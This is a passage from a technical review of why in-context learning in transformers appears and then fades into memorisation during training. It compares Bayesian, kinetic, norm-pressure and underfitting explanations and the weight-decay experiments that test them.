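$$\hat f_3(z) \approx \hat{\boldsymbol\mu}^\top\mathbf x + \frac{d}{J+d+1}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{J} y_j\mathbf x_j - \frac{J}{d}\,\hat{\boldsymbol\mu}\Big)^{\!\top}\mathbf x .$$

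The truncated predictor resembles ridge because both are close to a multiple of the same sum. Turnbull and Simon scale the inputs so that, for a long context, the matrix $X^\top X$ in the ridge formula is close to $J/d$ times the identity. The ridge estimate is then close to $(d/J)\sum_j y_j\mathbf x_j$, and the truncated predictor has nearly the same factor in front of the sum. Ridge is therefore roughly dMMSE with everything above degree three removed. The match is weaker for short contexts. On average the truncated predictor recovers a fraction $J/(J+d+1)$ of a new task vector, which is 62.5 per cent for 15 examples and eight components, and 92 per cent for 100 examples.

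Memorisation comes from the higher-degree components. The degree-five component depends on the skewness of the set of training tasks, the degree-seven component on its kurtosis (how heavy its tails are), and so on up through the higher cumulants, which measure departures from a normal distribution. These cumulants are all zero for a normal distribution, and ridge is the best predictor for normally distributed tasks, so ridge has none of these components. But any finite sample of tasks is slightly skewed and heavy-tailed by chance, which distinguishes the training tasks from new ones. When the learner has enough data to detect these differences, its estimates move towards the nearest training task and its error on new tasks rises.

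On this view, a network can generalise even though its objective favours memorising, because it moves towards dMMSE throughout training and passes close to ridge on the way. It does so after about $J^2d^2/2$ training examples, which is only about 610 for contexts of seven examples with five components. Having more tasks delays memorisation indirectly, because a larger sample of tasks is closer to normal and so has smaller higher-order statistics. Removing those statistics by hand, with the number of tasks fixed, should also delay it. As in the Bayesian theory, generalisation can't be permanent, because with unlimited data the kernel learner memorises any finite set of tasks.

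The mathematics covers only linear regression with normally distributed inputs, and nobody has shown that copying a label from the context is a truncated form of CIWL. In 2025, Singh and colleagues proposed a looser version of the same idea for the Omniglot task. They argue that a transient solution has to be useful, fast to learn and "on the way" to the late one, meaning that the two share a subcircuit, and that the parts they don't share compete.

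### The predictions side by side

The table below shows how each explanation predicts each intervention will affect a switch from a generalising solution to a memorising one during a training run. "Slowed" means the experimenter lowers the learning speed of the early solution's subcircuit, and "frozen" means its weights stay fixed once it has formed. A dash means the explanation makes no prediction, which is different from predicting no change. Several entries follow from the formulas, but no researcher has published them as predictions. The capacity limit has its own row because its entry for wider models differs from that of capacity competition.

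Adding tasks does little to distinguish the explanations, since most of them predict a later switch. Changing the statistics of a fixed number of tasks is more informative. Turnbull and Simon's theory predicts the direction of the effect in advance, while the Bayesian explanation requires calculating the new loss and complexity gaps first. Slowing a subcircuit separates the kinetic explanation from the Bayesian one, because an ideal Bayesian learner's odds depend on the data and the two solutions, not on how fast one part of a network learns. The entries for freezing assume that the late solution doesn't use the frozen part. If it does, freezing that part may not affect the switch even under capacity competition.

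| Explanation | No weight decay | Wider model | More tasks | Altered task statistics | Early subcircuit slowed | Early subcircuit frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm pressure | No switch | — | Later or never, if storing tasks takes larger weights | — | Same final solution | No switch |
| Capacity competition | — | Later, with a milder fade | — | — | Earlier | No switch, or a weaker late solution |
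| Capacity limit | — | Switch becomes possible at higher task diversity | No switch above the limit | — | No change | — |
| Kinetic | Classification: no switch. Regression and Markov chains: no change | — | Later | Later if memorising becomes slower | Earlier, or no transient solution at all | Early solution stays, late one grows slowly beside it |
| Bayesian | No change, apart from smaller terms | — | Later, by more than the increase in tasks | Later if the loss gap shrinks; common classes before rare ones | No change | — |
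| Underfitting | No change | — | Later | Later if skewness and kurtosis shrink | — | — |

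## Why ordinary training curves cannot tell the explanations apart

In a single unmodified training run, performance on new tasks rises, stays high for a while and then falls. Norm pressure, learning speed and a Bayesian trade-off can all produce this same curve. The predictions of the five explanations differ far more when an experimenter changes the weight decay, the width of the network or the training data.

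### One curve, three models

Suppose that a network trains on batches of 1,024 sequences and that the late solution overtakes the early one at step 10,000. The late solution's share of the network's output is 12 per cent at step 6,000 and 88 per cent at step 14,000. With $t$ for the training step and $\sigma$ for the logistic function, this share is

$$s(t) = \sigma(0.0005\,t - 5).$$

If the early solution takes a few hundred steps to form, the network's score on new tasks is roughly $(1-e^{-t/500})(1-s(t))$. The score climbs to 97 per cent by about step 2,500, then falls to 50 per cent at step 10,000 and below 1 per cent by step 20,000.

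In their simplest forms, three of the explanations give this curve. In the norm-pressure version, the loss keeps the late solution's weights at a constant size but does not maintain the early solution's weights, so weight decay shrinks them by a factor of $e^{-r\lambda t}$, where $r$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the weight decay. In the kinetic version, the early solution keeps its strength while the late one grows in proportion to its own size, as a circuit that multiplies several weights together does at first. The Bayesian version is the log-odds formula of Wurgaft and colleagues without diminishing returns ($a = 0$).

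| Model | What 0.0005 per step stands for | What 5 stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Norm pressure | $r\lambda$, for example $r = 0.005$ and $\lambda = 0.1$ | The early solution starts 148 times as strong as the late one ($\log 148 \approx 5$) |
| Kinetic | The late solution's growth rate, which doubles its strength every 1,386 steps | The same head start of 148 to 1 |
| Bayesian | $g\,\Delta L$, for example $g = 0.05$ and a loss gap of 0.01 | A complexity gap $\Delta Q$ of 5 |

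Measuring the curve more precisely would not help, because the three formulas are identical. Adding diminishing returns to the Bayesian version would hardly help. Setting $a = 0.5$ and raising the complexity gap from 5 to 10 leaves the crossover at step 10,000 and changes the share by at most about three percentage points, which the difference between two random starts could easily hide. So even within the Bayesian model, the curve doesn't determine the size of the complexity gap.

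The models differ inside the network. By step 10,000, the early solution has shrunk to 1/148 of its original strength in the norm-pressure model, while in the kinetic model it has not weakened. But a behavioural test that both solutions can answer measures only their relative strength.

Sometimes the training settings rule out an explanation that fits the curve. When Carroll and colleagues trained a network on 64 regression tasks, its loss on new tasks was lowest at step 9,200 of 150,000 and then rose as the network moved to dMMSE. They used no weight decay, so an explicit weight penalty can't have caused the switch. Someone with only the curve could still have fitted a decay rate to it.

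One model can also combine the explanations. In the minimal model of Nguyen and Reddy, the strength of ICL after it has formed depends only on $c_3/\lambda_w$, the ratio of the remaining error to the weight decay on the attention head, so halving both leaves the strength unchanged. Even a researcher who knew this model was correct couldn't infer how fast it memorises from how ICL fades without knowing the weight decay.

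### A prior on the weights and a penalty on the weights

One source of the overlap is algebraic. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the weights before any data. Take a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $v$ for each weight. After $n$ examples with average loss $L_n$, the negative logarithm of the learner's belief in the weights $\theta$ is, apart from a constant,

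$$n\,L_n(\theta) + \frac{1}{2v}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

Dividing by $n$ gives the average loss plus a penalty on the squared norm, which is exactly the form of L2 regularisation:

$$L_n(\theta) + \frac{1}{2vn}\lVert\theta\rVert^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{vn}.$$

However, the prior's penalty matches weight decay at only one value of $n$, because it shrinks as $1/n$ while experimenters normally keep $\lambda$ fixed. Suppose the early solution has a squared norm of 60, the late one has 100, and the late one's loss is lower by 0.001. With a prior variance of 1, the late solution has an extra penalty of $20/n$. At 10,000 examples that is 0.002, the same as under a fixed weight decay of $10^{-4}$, so the early solution has the lower total loss for both learners. Beyond 20,000 examples, the late solution has the lower total loss for the Bayesian learner. Under fixed weight decay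 the extra penalty stays at 0.002, so the early solution remains better however long training lasts.

A prior loses its influence as the number of data points $n$ grows, but a fixed penalty still affects which solution is best at the end of training. Lowering the penalty coefficient $\lambda$ in proportion to $1/n$ during training would imitate the prior. The Bayesian explanation does not depend mainly on the prior over the weights. In the free-energy formula that Carroll and colleagues use, the prior enters only through the smaller terms, and the complexity term comes from the shape of the loss around each solution.

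### More evidence or more time

In most of these experiments, every batch contains new sequences. After $t$ updates with batch size $B$, the network has seen $n = Bt$ sequences, so the training curve has the same shape whether it is plotted against sequences or updates. The Bayesian explanation attributes the switch to the growth of $n$ and the kinetic explanation attributes it to the growth of $t$, but in an ordinary run the two grow in proportion.

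This also makes the Bayesian fit more flexible than it looks. In the worked example, the crossover comes after 10,000 updates, or 10.24 million sequences. With a complexity gap of 20, Carroll and colleagues' crossover condition requires a loss gap of 0.018 if $n$ counts updates, but only 0.00003, almost 600 times smaller, if it counts sequences. The formula is only a qualitative guide to training, so it doesn't determine whether $n$ should count updates or sequences.

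Learning speed also affects how closely training resembles Bayesian inference at all. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) sets out a standard way to sample weights from a Bayesian learner's beliefs: follow the gradient of the summed loss in tiny steps and add random noise of a particular strength, the temperature $T = 1$. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026), a Bayesian theory of how heads that copy from the context emerge, uses the same method and points out that a higher temperature gives the prior more influence. Ordinary training has noise too, because each batch is a random sample. For a variant called natural gradient descent, *Stochastic natural gradient descent draws posterior samples in function space* (2018) derives the temperature of this noise near a minimum, for a dataset of $n$ examples:

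$$T \approx \frac{r\,n}{2B}.$$

Changing the learning rate or the batch size alters both the pace of training and the balance between data and prior.

### Simple, fast and small

The explanations also overlap because simple solutions tend to be quick to learn and to need small weights. In kernel regression, the method that Turnbull and Simon use, simplicity, learning speed and small weights coincide exactly because all three depend on a component's eigenvalue $\rho$. Gradient descent learns the component at a rate proportional to $\rho$, a component of size $q$ adds $q^2/\rho$ to the squared norm of the solution, and the matching Bayesian prior gives the component's size a variance of $\rho$.

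If two components of equal size have eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, the second takes 100 times as long to learn and adds 100 times as much to the squared norm. Under the prior, its typical size is a tenth of the first's. A researcher who finds that the first component appears earlier could correctly attribute this to its faster learning, smaller norm or higher prior probability, because the eigenvalue determines all three.

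Transformers follow this rule less strictly. In grokking, the memorising solution appears first although it needs larger weights, so speed favours that solution while small weight norm favours the generalising one. Such cases are more informative than those in which every property favours the same solution.

### A close fit and its limits

The hierarchical Bayesian model of Wurgaft and colleagues is the most thorough attempt to fit a single explanation to training runs. It is hierarchical because it uses Bayesian inference at two levels, within each predictor to infer the task and across the two predictors to weigh them against each other.

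Wurgaft and colleagues ran their tests on in-context regression, a noisy version of Nguyen and Reddy's classification task, and a simpler task they call Balls and Urns. An urn holds balls of 8, 12 or 16 types in fixed proportions, and a transformer receives a series of draws and predicts the next ball. The memorising predictor infers which training urn the draws probably came from. The generalising predictor just counts how often each type has been drawn and adds one to each count.

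The experiments varied the context length, the dimension of the task and the width of the MLP, giving 72 sets of eleven training runs with between 4 and 4,096 tasks. The constants $g$ (evidence), $a$ (diminishing returns) and $b$ (complexity) were fitted separately for each set. Each fit used 80 per cent of the combinations of training time and task diversity and held back the rest.

The model predicted the networks' outputs very well. It explained an average of 97 per cent of the variance in regression, had an agreement rate of 0.92 in classification, and reached a rank correlation of 0.97 in Balls and Urns. In all three tasks, the weight it gave the memorising predictor had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the measured relative distance. When Wurgaft and colleagues removed $a$, the model memorised much too quickly, and when they removed $b$, it penalised complexity too harshly.

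This is much stronger evidence than a fit to one curve. The rise-and-fall curve in the worked example needs two numbers, so fitting eleven such runs separately would need 22. The Bayesian model uses three constants for all eleven, and these have to account for the effect of task diversity as well as the effect of time. A rival explanation would have to do the same, and some simple versions of norm pressure would probably fail.

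The fit of Wurgaft and colleagues' formula doesn't show that accumulating evidence causes the switch. They compared the formula with reduced versions of itself, not with a kinetic model that had three constants of its own. The held-out conditions lie on the same grid as the fitted ones, so they test whether the formula can interpolate, not whether it still holds after an intervention.

Learning speed also enters the formula through the evidence term. Wurgaft and colleagues define the effective number of samples as the network's reduction in loss over $N$ updates, divided by the reduction an ideal Bayesian learner would achieve in one update. This gives $gN^{1-a}$, where $a$ describes how quickly the network's loss falls and $g$ depends on the initial loss and on settings such as the batch size. Either constant could absorb a kinetic effect without making the fit worse.

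The model's fit also depends on some adjustments. The model applies only after an early period of training, because an untrained network doesn't resemble either predictor, so it doesn't explain the initial rise. In three classification settings, the networks tended to memorise a few items even though the compressed files for the two predictors were about the same size. Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the size of the generalising predictor's code by five in those settings to restore the fit.

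The learning-rate schedule also mattered. At a constant learning rate, the networks levelled off before they had fully adopted the memorising predictor, contrary to the formula. A gradually falling rate brought them closer to that predictor, but in regression this worked with 500 warm-up steps and failed with 5,000. Warm-up is not part of the formula's trade-off between loss and complexity, so its effect suggests that the path of training also matters.

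Wurgaft and colleagues call their model a rational analysis, a term from cognitive science for explaining behaviour as the best adaptation to a task under given limits. They don't explain how gradient descent would weigh loss against complexity, leaving that to studies of circuits and learning dynamics. They do take the model's predictive power as support for its faithfulness, which is reasonable if "faithful" means that it gets the outputs right.

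The same measurements can support different views on whether a switch is under way. Raventós and colleagues saw that above a certain task diversity the distance to ridge kept shrinking, and concluded that more training only brings the network closer to ridge. In runs with 256 and 512 tasks, Wurgaft and colleagues found that the distance to dMMSE was also shrinking, and faster, so relative distance was moving slowly towards memorising. They interpreted this as a switch that would finish with enough training, which fits the Bayesian formula. But a network that approaches both predictors and then stops would look the same until it stopped.

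Even a correct Bayesian calculation does not guarantee a matching change during training. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) studies a tiny network that stores six features in two dimensions and whose solutions form polygons. The Bayesian learner moves from a pentagon to a hexagon as data accumulate, but the researchers never saw gradient descent make that move. They propose that switches in training usually have a Bayesian counterpart, but state that the two are not necessarily related. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, the theory matched networks trained with Adam, a common form of gradient descent, partly because the researchers excluded runs that got stuck in poor solutions.

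### What a discriminating experiment needs

An experiment can separate two explanations only if it independently varies factors that are linked in ordinary training, such as examples and updates, or a solution's simplicity and how fast it is learned. Gibson and colleagues change how fast one subcircuit learns while keeping the other's learning speed the same.

The researcher also has to derive the direction of the effect before looking at the result, because a model with adjustable constants can be tuned afterwards to fit a surprise. Nguyen and Reddy, for example, predicted that in-context learning (ICL) would often fail to form if every context contained exactly 50 labels of each kind. In a randomly drawn context, one label is usually slightly more common than the other, and the query is slightly more likely to have that label. Their equations imply that this slight imbalance pushes the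 attention head towards ICL. When they balanced the labels, far fewer of their networks acquired ICL. This result supports their account of how ICL forms, but it doesn't test why ICL fades.

Controls for side effects matter because almost every training setting affects several things at once. Runs can also differ by chance. Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 copies of their network that differed only in their random start, at a task diversity close to the point where the network begins to generalise. Some acquired ICL early, others never did, and few fell in between. Comparing one run with an intervention to one without it could therefore easily show a difference that the intervention did not cause. Carroll and colleagues started all their main runs from the same weights, which removes this difference between runs but leaves open whether another start would give the same result.

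### Separating data from updates

Changing the batch size or the learning rate looks like an easy way to break the link between examples and updates. For the worked example, the table shows when the crossover should come if the number of examples controls it, and when it should come if the amount of training does. The second column assumes plain gradient descent, where progress depends on the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates.

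| Change | If examples control the switch | If training time controls it | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double the batch size | 5,000 updates | 10,000 updates | Half the noise temperature |
| Halve the learning rate | 10,000 updates | 20,000 updates | Half the noise temperature |
| Double both | 5,000 updates | 5,000 updates | None on the noise temperature |
| Reuse one million sequences | No switch | About 10,000 updates | The network may memorise individual sequences |

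The third row presents a problem because the noise temperature depends on the ratio of learning rate to batch size. Both explanations predict the same result when a change keeps this ratio constant, and any change that makes their predictions differ also changes the noise. With fresh data, a researcher would therefore need a further control, such as adding artificial noise to the gradients of the larger batches.

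Reusing a fixed dataset avoids this, because the batch size and learning rate can stay the same. One million sequences is about a tenth of the data the network had seen at its crossover. If the number of examples controls the switch, a Bayesian learner should still favour the early solution after any number of passes. If training time controls it, the switch should come after about ten passes.

The network may get worse at new tasks because it has memorised the particular training sequences, including their noise. Testing it on fresh sequences from the training tasks would check for this. A network that has moved to dMMSE does better than ridge on these sequences, while one that has only memorised its dataset does worse. Training on several dataset sizes, both above and below ten million, would show whether the switch to dMMSE depends on a threshold in the amount of data.

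Even a clean result would not distinguish all the explanations. If norm pressure is the cause, the solution's disappearance should depend on training time, because weight decay acts at every update whether or not the data are new. The underfitting explanation, at least in its kernel version, implies that it depends on the number of examples instead.

No one appears to have run this design on a transient solution in a transformer. The nearest experiment is by Raventós and colleagues, who doubled the amount of data in two ways. They raised the batch size from 256 to 512 while keeping training at 500,000 steps, and separately raised the number of steps to one million while keeping the batch size at 256. Both changes had very similar effects on the distances to ridge and dMMSE and gave the same task diversity threshold, between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks. They conclude that the number of sequences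 is the key factor.

That result is weaker evidence than it seems against the number of updates being the sole cause. The experiments compared networks mostly at the end of training, not at the time of the switch, and every sequence was new. The runs also used the largest stable learning rate. Larger batches often allow larger learning rates. If that happened here, the network would have made more progress per update, and the kinetic explanation would predict the same outcome.

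Turnbull and Simon separated the effect of dataset size from that of training time by using kernel regression, which computes its solution directly from a dataset and has no training time. With 16 training tasks, its error on new tasks fell and then rose as the dataset grew. More data can therefore produce a transient solution without any updates. Conversely, Nguyen and Reddy's equations produce a transient solution in a model that includes training time but has no variable for the amount of evidence.

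The missing experiment would take little computing time. Each of Carroll and colleagues' runs took three to four hours on Google's AI chips, so 20 runs, covering five dataset sizes with four random starts each, would take 60 to 80 hours.

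## Removing, adding and redirecting weight decay

Weight decay is the easiest suspected cause to test because the experimenter can set it directly, including to zero. If explicit pressure toward smaller weights causes the switch between solutions, the switch should disappear without decay and come sooner as decay gets stronger. But if the early solution has the smaller weights, stronger decay should preserve it. Published experiments on in-context learning (ICL) have found both patterns, and which one appears depends partly on which weights are decayed.

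### How to run the test

A full test compares runs with no decay, runs with the same decay on every weight at several strengths, and runs with decay on one component at a time, such as the attention layers or the MLPs. It also records the norm of each component at every checkpoint. Without those records, the claim that one solution has smaller weights is only a guess based on which solution persisted. Two solutions can use the same layer, so a component's norm doesn't give the norm of either solution. It is cleaner to train a separate network for each solution, on data that only that solution can fit, and compare the networks' norms at the same loss.

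The runs must be long, because a short run can't show whether weight decay has prevented a switch or only delayed it. In the 12-layer Omniglot networks, for example, ICL had not yet peaked at 500,000 steps, so a comparison of decay strengths that stopped there would miss the decline.

When an L2 penalty is part of the loss, its strength $\lambda$ is not comparable between experiments with Adam and experiments with plain gradient descent. Under plain gradient descent, the penalty is equivalent to shrinking the weights directly. Adam divides each weight's gradient, and so the penalty's contribution to it, by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. If a weight's only gradient is $\lambda\theta$ from the penalty, Adam divides this by roughly its own size, so the weight shrinks by about the learning rate at every step, whether $\lambda$ is $10^{-6}$ or $10^{-4}$. The same penalty has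 little effect on a weight with large gradients from the data.

An experimenter can also apply weight decay for only part of training. *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026) did this with transformers that could either reason or memorise, training them for 20,000 steps. Decay during the first 5,000 steps left accuracy on unfamiliar problems at 15 per cent, the same as with no decay. The same amount of decay in a 5,000-step window starting anywhere between steps 2,500 and 12,500 raised accuracy to about 91 per cent, matching decay throughout training. A similar experiment on transient ICL could apply decay only before the switch or only during it, to show when, if ever, norm pressure matters.

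### Decay that preserves in-context learning

In 2023, Singh and colleagues trained their 12-layer Omniglot transformers with Adam and added a penalty on the squared weights to the loss. They tested a range of penalty strengths, with two random starts for each setting. ICL faded when there was no penalty. As they raised the penalty, the decline became gentler and then vanished, at least within the training period. In some of these runs, in-weights learning (IWL) was transient instead, with accuracy on the IWL test rising a little and then falling.

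ICL faded again at strengths above $10^{-4}$. This was probably not the same kind of switch, because accuracy on the IWL test never rose above zero and the total training loss levelled off at a higher value. Singh and colleagues concluded that the penalty was too strong for the network to learn properly. But the IWL test can't detect context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL), so a switch to that hybrid remains possible.

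They then applied weight decay to one part of the network at a time. ICL still faded with decay on only the attention layers, but it faded much less with decay on only the MLP layers or only the image encoder. Earlier research had found that MLP layers store much of what a transformer memorises, so penalising their weights should make memorising harder.

Singh and colleagues interpreted the component results as evidence of competition between circuits, but other explanations predict the same outcome. Penalising the weights that store the labels slows memorisation, as the kinetic explanation requires, and also increases the penalty on the memorising solution, as norm pressure requires. The run without weight decay is more informative because ICL faded there with no explicit penalty on any weight.

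Singh and colleagues reported no measurements of the norms, so their claim that ICL has the smaller norm rests only on the effect of the penalty.

### Decay that ends in-context learning

Nguyen and Reddy trained their one-layer transformer with plain stochastic gradient descent and a default weight decay of $10^{-10}$. At their learning rate of 0.01, decay this weak would take about 700 billion steps to halve an unused weight, so it is effectively zero. ICL faded only when they penalised the attention head more heavily than the MLP.

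Their minimal model, described earlier, shows why. Once ICL has formed, the logit of the correct label is the sum of $w$ from the attention head and $\phi_+$ from the MLP's memory. The loss on one item is then

$$\log\big(1+e^{-(\phi_+ + w)}\big) \approx e^{-\phi_+}\,e^{-w},$$

because $\log(1+x)$ is close to $x$ when $x$ is small. Averaging over the training items gives $c_3 e^{-w}$, where $c_3$ is the average of $e^{-\phi_+}$. It starts near 1 and falls towards zero as the MLP memorises. With a penalty of $\lambda w^2/2$ on the head, gradient descent changes $w$ at the rate

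$$\frac{dw}{dt} = c_3 e^{-w} - \lambda w .$$

The first term is the remaining error, which strengthens the head, and the second is the decay, which weakens it. They balance when

$$w\,e^{w} = \frac{c_3}{\lambda}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w = W\!\left(\frac{c_3}{\lambda}\right).$$

The Lambert function $W$ is simply the inverse of $we^w$: it returns the number $w$ for which $we^w$ has a given value.

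With $\lambda = 0.001$, before the MLP has memorised anything, $c_3 = 1$ and $w = W(1000) \approx 5.25$, so the head alone gives the correct label a probability of 99.5 per cent. When $c_3$ has fallen to 0.001, $w = W(1) \approx 0.57$ and this probability is only 64 per cent.

The balance reaches $w = 1$ when $c_3$ is about $2.7\lambda$. With weaker decay, the fading therefore still happens in this model, but only after the MLP has memorised more completely. Nguyen and Reddy found that $c_3$ could fall below $10^{-5}$ in their MLPs, so even weak decay should eventually cause the fading.

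The formula assumes $w$ is large, so it becomes unreliable just as ICL disappears. Suppose the MLP has perfectly memorised all but one item in a thousand, and gives that item a logit of zero. Then $c_3$ is 0.001 and the formula gives 0.57, but the loss without the approximation gives about 0.40. The derivation also assumes the head stays sharply focused on the matching item. In their simulations of this model, Nguyen and Reddy also penalised the parameter that controls this focus, and the error that keeps that parameter high shrinks along with $w$. The 0.57 therefore shows that ICL has mostly gone, but doesn't predict precisely how much remains.

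Nguyen and Reddy varied the strength of weight decay on the attention layer of the full one-layer transformer. They recorded the time of fading as the point when accuracy on new items, having reached 99 per cent, fell to 90 per cent. ICL faded earlier with stronger decay. In some runs ICL never formed, which the theory predicts when decay is too strong, and in others it formed but did not fade before training ended.

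The model also predicts how the scores on the two tests should be related during the fading. On an ICL test, the head finds the right item and the loss is about $e^{-w}$. On an IWL test the context contains no match, so the head copies the label of an irrelevant item. That label is wrong half the time, at a cost of about $w$, which makes the average loss about $w/2$. Together these give

$$L_{\text{IWL}} \approx -\tfrac12 \log L_{\text{ICL}}$$

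while ICL is strong. At $w = 5.25$, for example, the two losses are about 2.6 and 0.005. After ICL has faded, the same relation holds with the two losses exchanged. Runs of the full transformer in which ICL faded followed these curves closely. This is good evidence that the two parts contribute separately to the output, as the model assumes. It isn't evidence that decay is the only thing that could weaken the head, because the relation would hold for any cause that lowered $w$ in the same way.

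### What reconciles the results

A small extension of the minimal model accounts for much of the conflict. Let the attention head have decay $\lambda_A$ and the MLP decay $\lambda_M$. Suppose that for the same logit, the MLP needs $\kappa$ times the squared norm that the head needs. Training then minimises

$$e^{-(w+\phi)} + \frac{\lambda_A}{2}w^2 + \frac{\lambda_M}{2}\kappa\,\phi^2 .$$

Setting both derivatives to zero gives $\lambda_A w = \lambda_M\kappa\,\phi$. The share of the total logit that comes from ICL is therefore

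$$\frac{w}{w+\phi} = \frac{\kappa\lambda_M}{\lambda_A+\kappa\lambda_M}.$$

$\kappa$ should be large when there are many items to memorise, because the head copies any label with the same few weights. If $\kappa$ is 100, equal decay on attention and the MLP leaves ICL with 99 per cent of the logit. ICL's share falls to zero if only attention is decayed and rises to 100 per cent if only the MLP is. The shares would be equal if decay were 100 times as strong on attention as on the MLP. These percentages are only illustrative, because the logit of a deep MLP does not grow in proportion to its weights.

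| Decay on | Extended model | Singh and colleagues, 2023 | Nguyen and Reddy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | ICL persists | ICL faded | ICL persisted (minimal model) |
| All weights equally | ICL persists if $\kappa$ is large | ICL persisted at moderate strength | — |
| Attention only, or mainly | ICL fades | ICL faded | ICL faded |
| MLP only | ICL persists | Fading much weaker | — |

The two sets of experiments give consistent results for decay on attention, and the model also predicts the protective effect of decay on the MLP. But the experiments give different results without decay. In the Omniglot networks, ICL fades even then, so its fading under attention-only decay doesn't show that the decay caused it.

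The disagreement probably comes from the tasks. In Nguyen and Reddy's task, the query is an exact copy of an item in the context, so the head can match it almost perfectly. In Omniglot, the query is a different drawing of the same character, which makes the match less certain. If copying from the context leaves a small error that stored associations can remove, training will keep moving towards those associations even without weight decay. In 2025, Singh and colleagues made the matching drawing identical to the query, and ICL persisted.

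This is not conclusive, because the two setups also differ in depth, optimiser and number of labels. In a 12-layer network, the output of an attention head passes through later MLPs, so a penalty on the MLPs can weaken ICL as well as memorisation. Nguyen and Reddy suggest that this entanglement may explain the puzzling 2023 results. A direct test would add noise to the matching item in their task and train without weight decay. If a loss advantage is enough to cause fading, ICL should now fade.

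The component method is also limited to cases where the two solutions rely mainly on different components. The two-layer Omniglot network has no MLPs, and both ICL and CIWL rely on its attention heads, so decay on attention would penalise both strategies and the result would be hard to interpret.

### Switches with no decay

Several later experiments produced a switch without weight decay. In 2025, Singh and colleagues trained their two-layer networks with Adam and cross-entropy and listed no decay among their settings, and the networks switched from ICL to CIWL. Carroll and colleagues' regression transformers switched from ridge to dMMSE without decay. Turnbull and Simon trained 12-layer regression transformers with Adam and no decay, for 300,000 steps on 256 tasks. With ordinary random tasks, the transformers' predictions first approached ridge, then their error on new tasks rose as they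 memorised.

These results show that transient solutions can occur without explicit weight decay. Decay may still contribute to a switch, or cause one in a particular network, as it does in Nguyen and Reddy's. The regression results are less surprising than the Omniglot ones because dMMSE has a lower training loss, so gradient descent would be expected to move towards it.

### Norm bias without a penalty

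Setting weight decay to zero doesn't remove every effect of the weight norm. Once a network labels all its training examples correctly, larger logits still lower its cross-entropy. Gradient descent then tends to move towards solutions that get large logits from small weights, even though the objective doesn't penalise the norm.

A two-weight example shows how. Let two strategies have strengths $u$ and $v$ and together produce the logit $au + bv$, with a loss of $e^{-(au+bv)}$. Gradient descent changes them at the rates

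$$\frac{du}{dt} = a\,e^{-(au+bv)}, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = b\,e^{-(au+bv)} .$$

Starting from zero, the strengths therefore grow in the ratio $a:b$, which produces the largest logit for a given $u^2+v^2$. If $a = 3$ and $b = 1$, the more efficient strategy supplies 90 per cent of the logit. This bias also acts slowly, because the gradient shrinks as the loss falls. Raising the logit from 5 to 10 takes roughly 150 times as long as reaching 5, so a head start for the less efficient strategy could last a long time.

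Adam changes the bias by dividing each gradient by its typical size, so $u$ and $v$ grow at about the same speed and the efficient strategy supplies 75 per cent of the logit. In effect, Adam limits the largest single weight, while plain gradient descent limits the sum of squares. The bias under Adam, the optimiser in most of the transient ICL experiments, therefore need not favour the solution with the smaller sum of squares. Adam's steps also don't shrink with the gradient, so the logit can grow much faster.

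Implicit bias could thus have the same effect as explicit decay in the Omniglot runs, but two findings make it unlikely to be the only cause. First, ICL in the two-layer network also declined on its own test, where it had no competitor. In the example, neither strength ever shrinks, so the efficient strategy could overtake the other on the Flip test, where they give different answers, but the weaker one should still pass a test of its own. Something must therefore have damaged ICL, such as changes to weights that both solutions share. Second, moderate L2 regularisation preserved ICL in 2023. If this means that ICL needs smaller weights, an implicit preference for small weights should also preserve it. This second argument is weaker, because the two kinds of norm may rank the solutions differently.

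Squared loss stops the logits from growing endlessly, because overshooting the target raises the loss. The regression experiments already use this loss, so their switches don't depend on the cross-entropy effect. Turnbull and Simon also found a transient solution in networks with fixed random features, where only the output layer learns. In their theory, these networks memorise by adding components to the early solution, which increases the norm, so norm pressure of either kind would oppose the switch to memorisation.

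Squared loss isn't a perfect control, because gradient descent from small starting weights can still favour small-norm solutions when several fit equally well. The Omniglot question also remains open until someone trains that network with squared loss on the labels. A milder change would keep cross-entropy but set the target probability to 0.95 instead of 1. With two labels, the loss is then lowest at a logit of about 2.9 and rises if the logit grows larger.

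Another control fixes the norm of each component by rescaling its weights after every update. Fixing only the norm of the whole network isn't enough, because growth in the MLP would then force the attention layers to shrink, creating the competition that the experiment should exclude. Fixing the norm also makes efficiency more important, because larger logits can then come only from better use of the same weights. If the network switches solutions under this control, the switch doesn't require weights to grow or shrink overall, but the more efficient solution could still have an advantage.

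No one appears to have tried squared loss or fixed norms on the Omniglot version of transient ICL. An easier first step would be to train without weight decay and measure the correct label's lead over the next-best label, divided by an appropriate measure of the weights. If norm bias drives the switch from ICL to CIWL, this ratio should rise during the switch.

### Resetting weights instead of shrinking them

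A more drastic intervention is to erase memorisation repeatedly. In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) studied what they call structural in-context learning (ICL), the ability to solve a task from its context even when the words are completely new. They tested it by replacing the learned vectors (embeddings) of some words with random ones. For example, a network can infer that "wug" is an adjective in "the gluck is wug" only by using the structure of the sentence.

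In saved checkpoints of BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, structural ICL appeared early and then fell to chance. It did the same in a small transformer on an artificial task that required working out whether a word was a noun or an adjective, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Ordinary ICL on familiar words lasted much longer and often never disappeared. Regularisation can preserve ordinary ICL, but Anand and colleagues report that it doesn't preserve structural ICL.

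Their remedy, active forgetting, resets the word embeddings to new random values at regular intervals during training. In the artificial task, structural ICL persisted and the network stopped relying on stored information about individual words. Resetting the embeddings resembles very strong decay on one component, but it doesn't isolate norm pressure. Any solution that depends on the old embeddings fails after a reset, so the resets also change which solution has the lower loss over the whole run. In Nguyen and Reddy's model, erasing the MLP's memory would similarly return $c_3$ to about 1 and restore the error that keeps the attention head strong.

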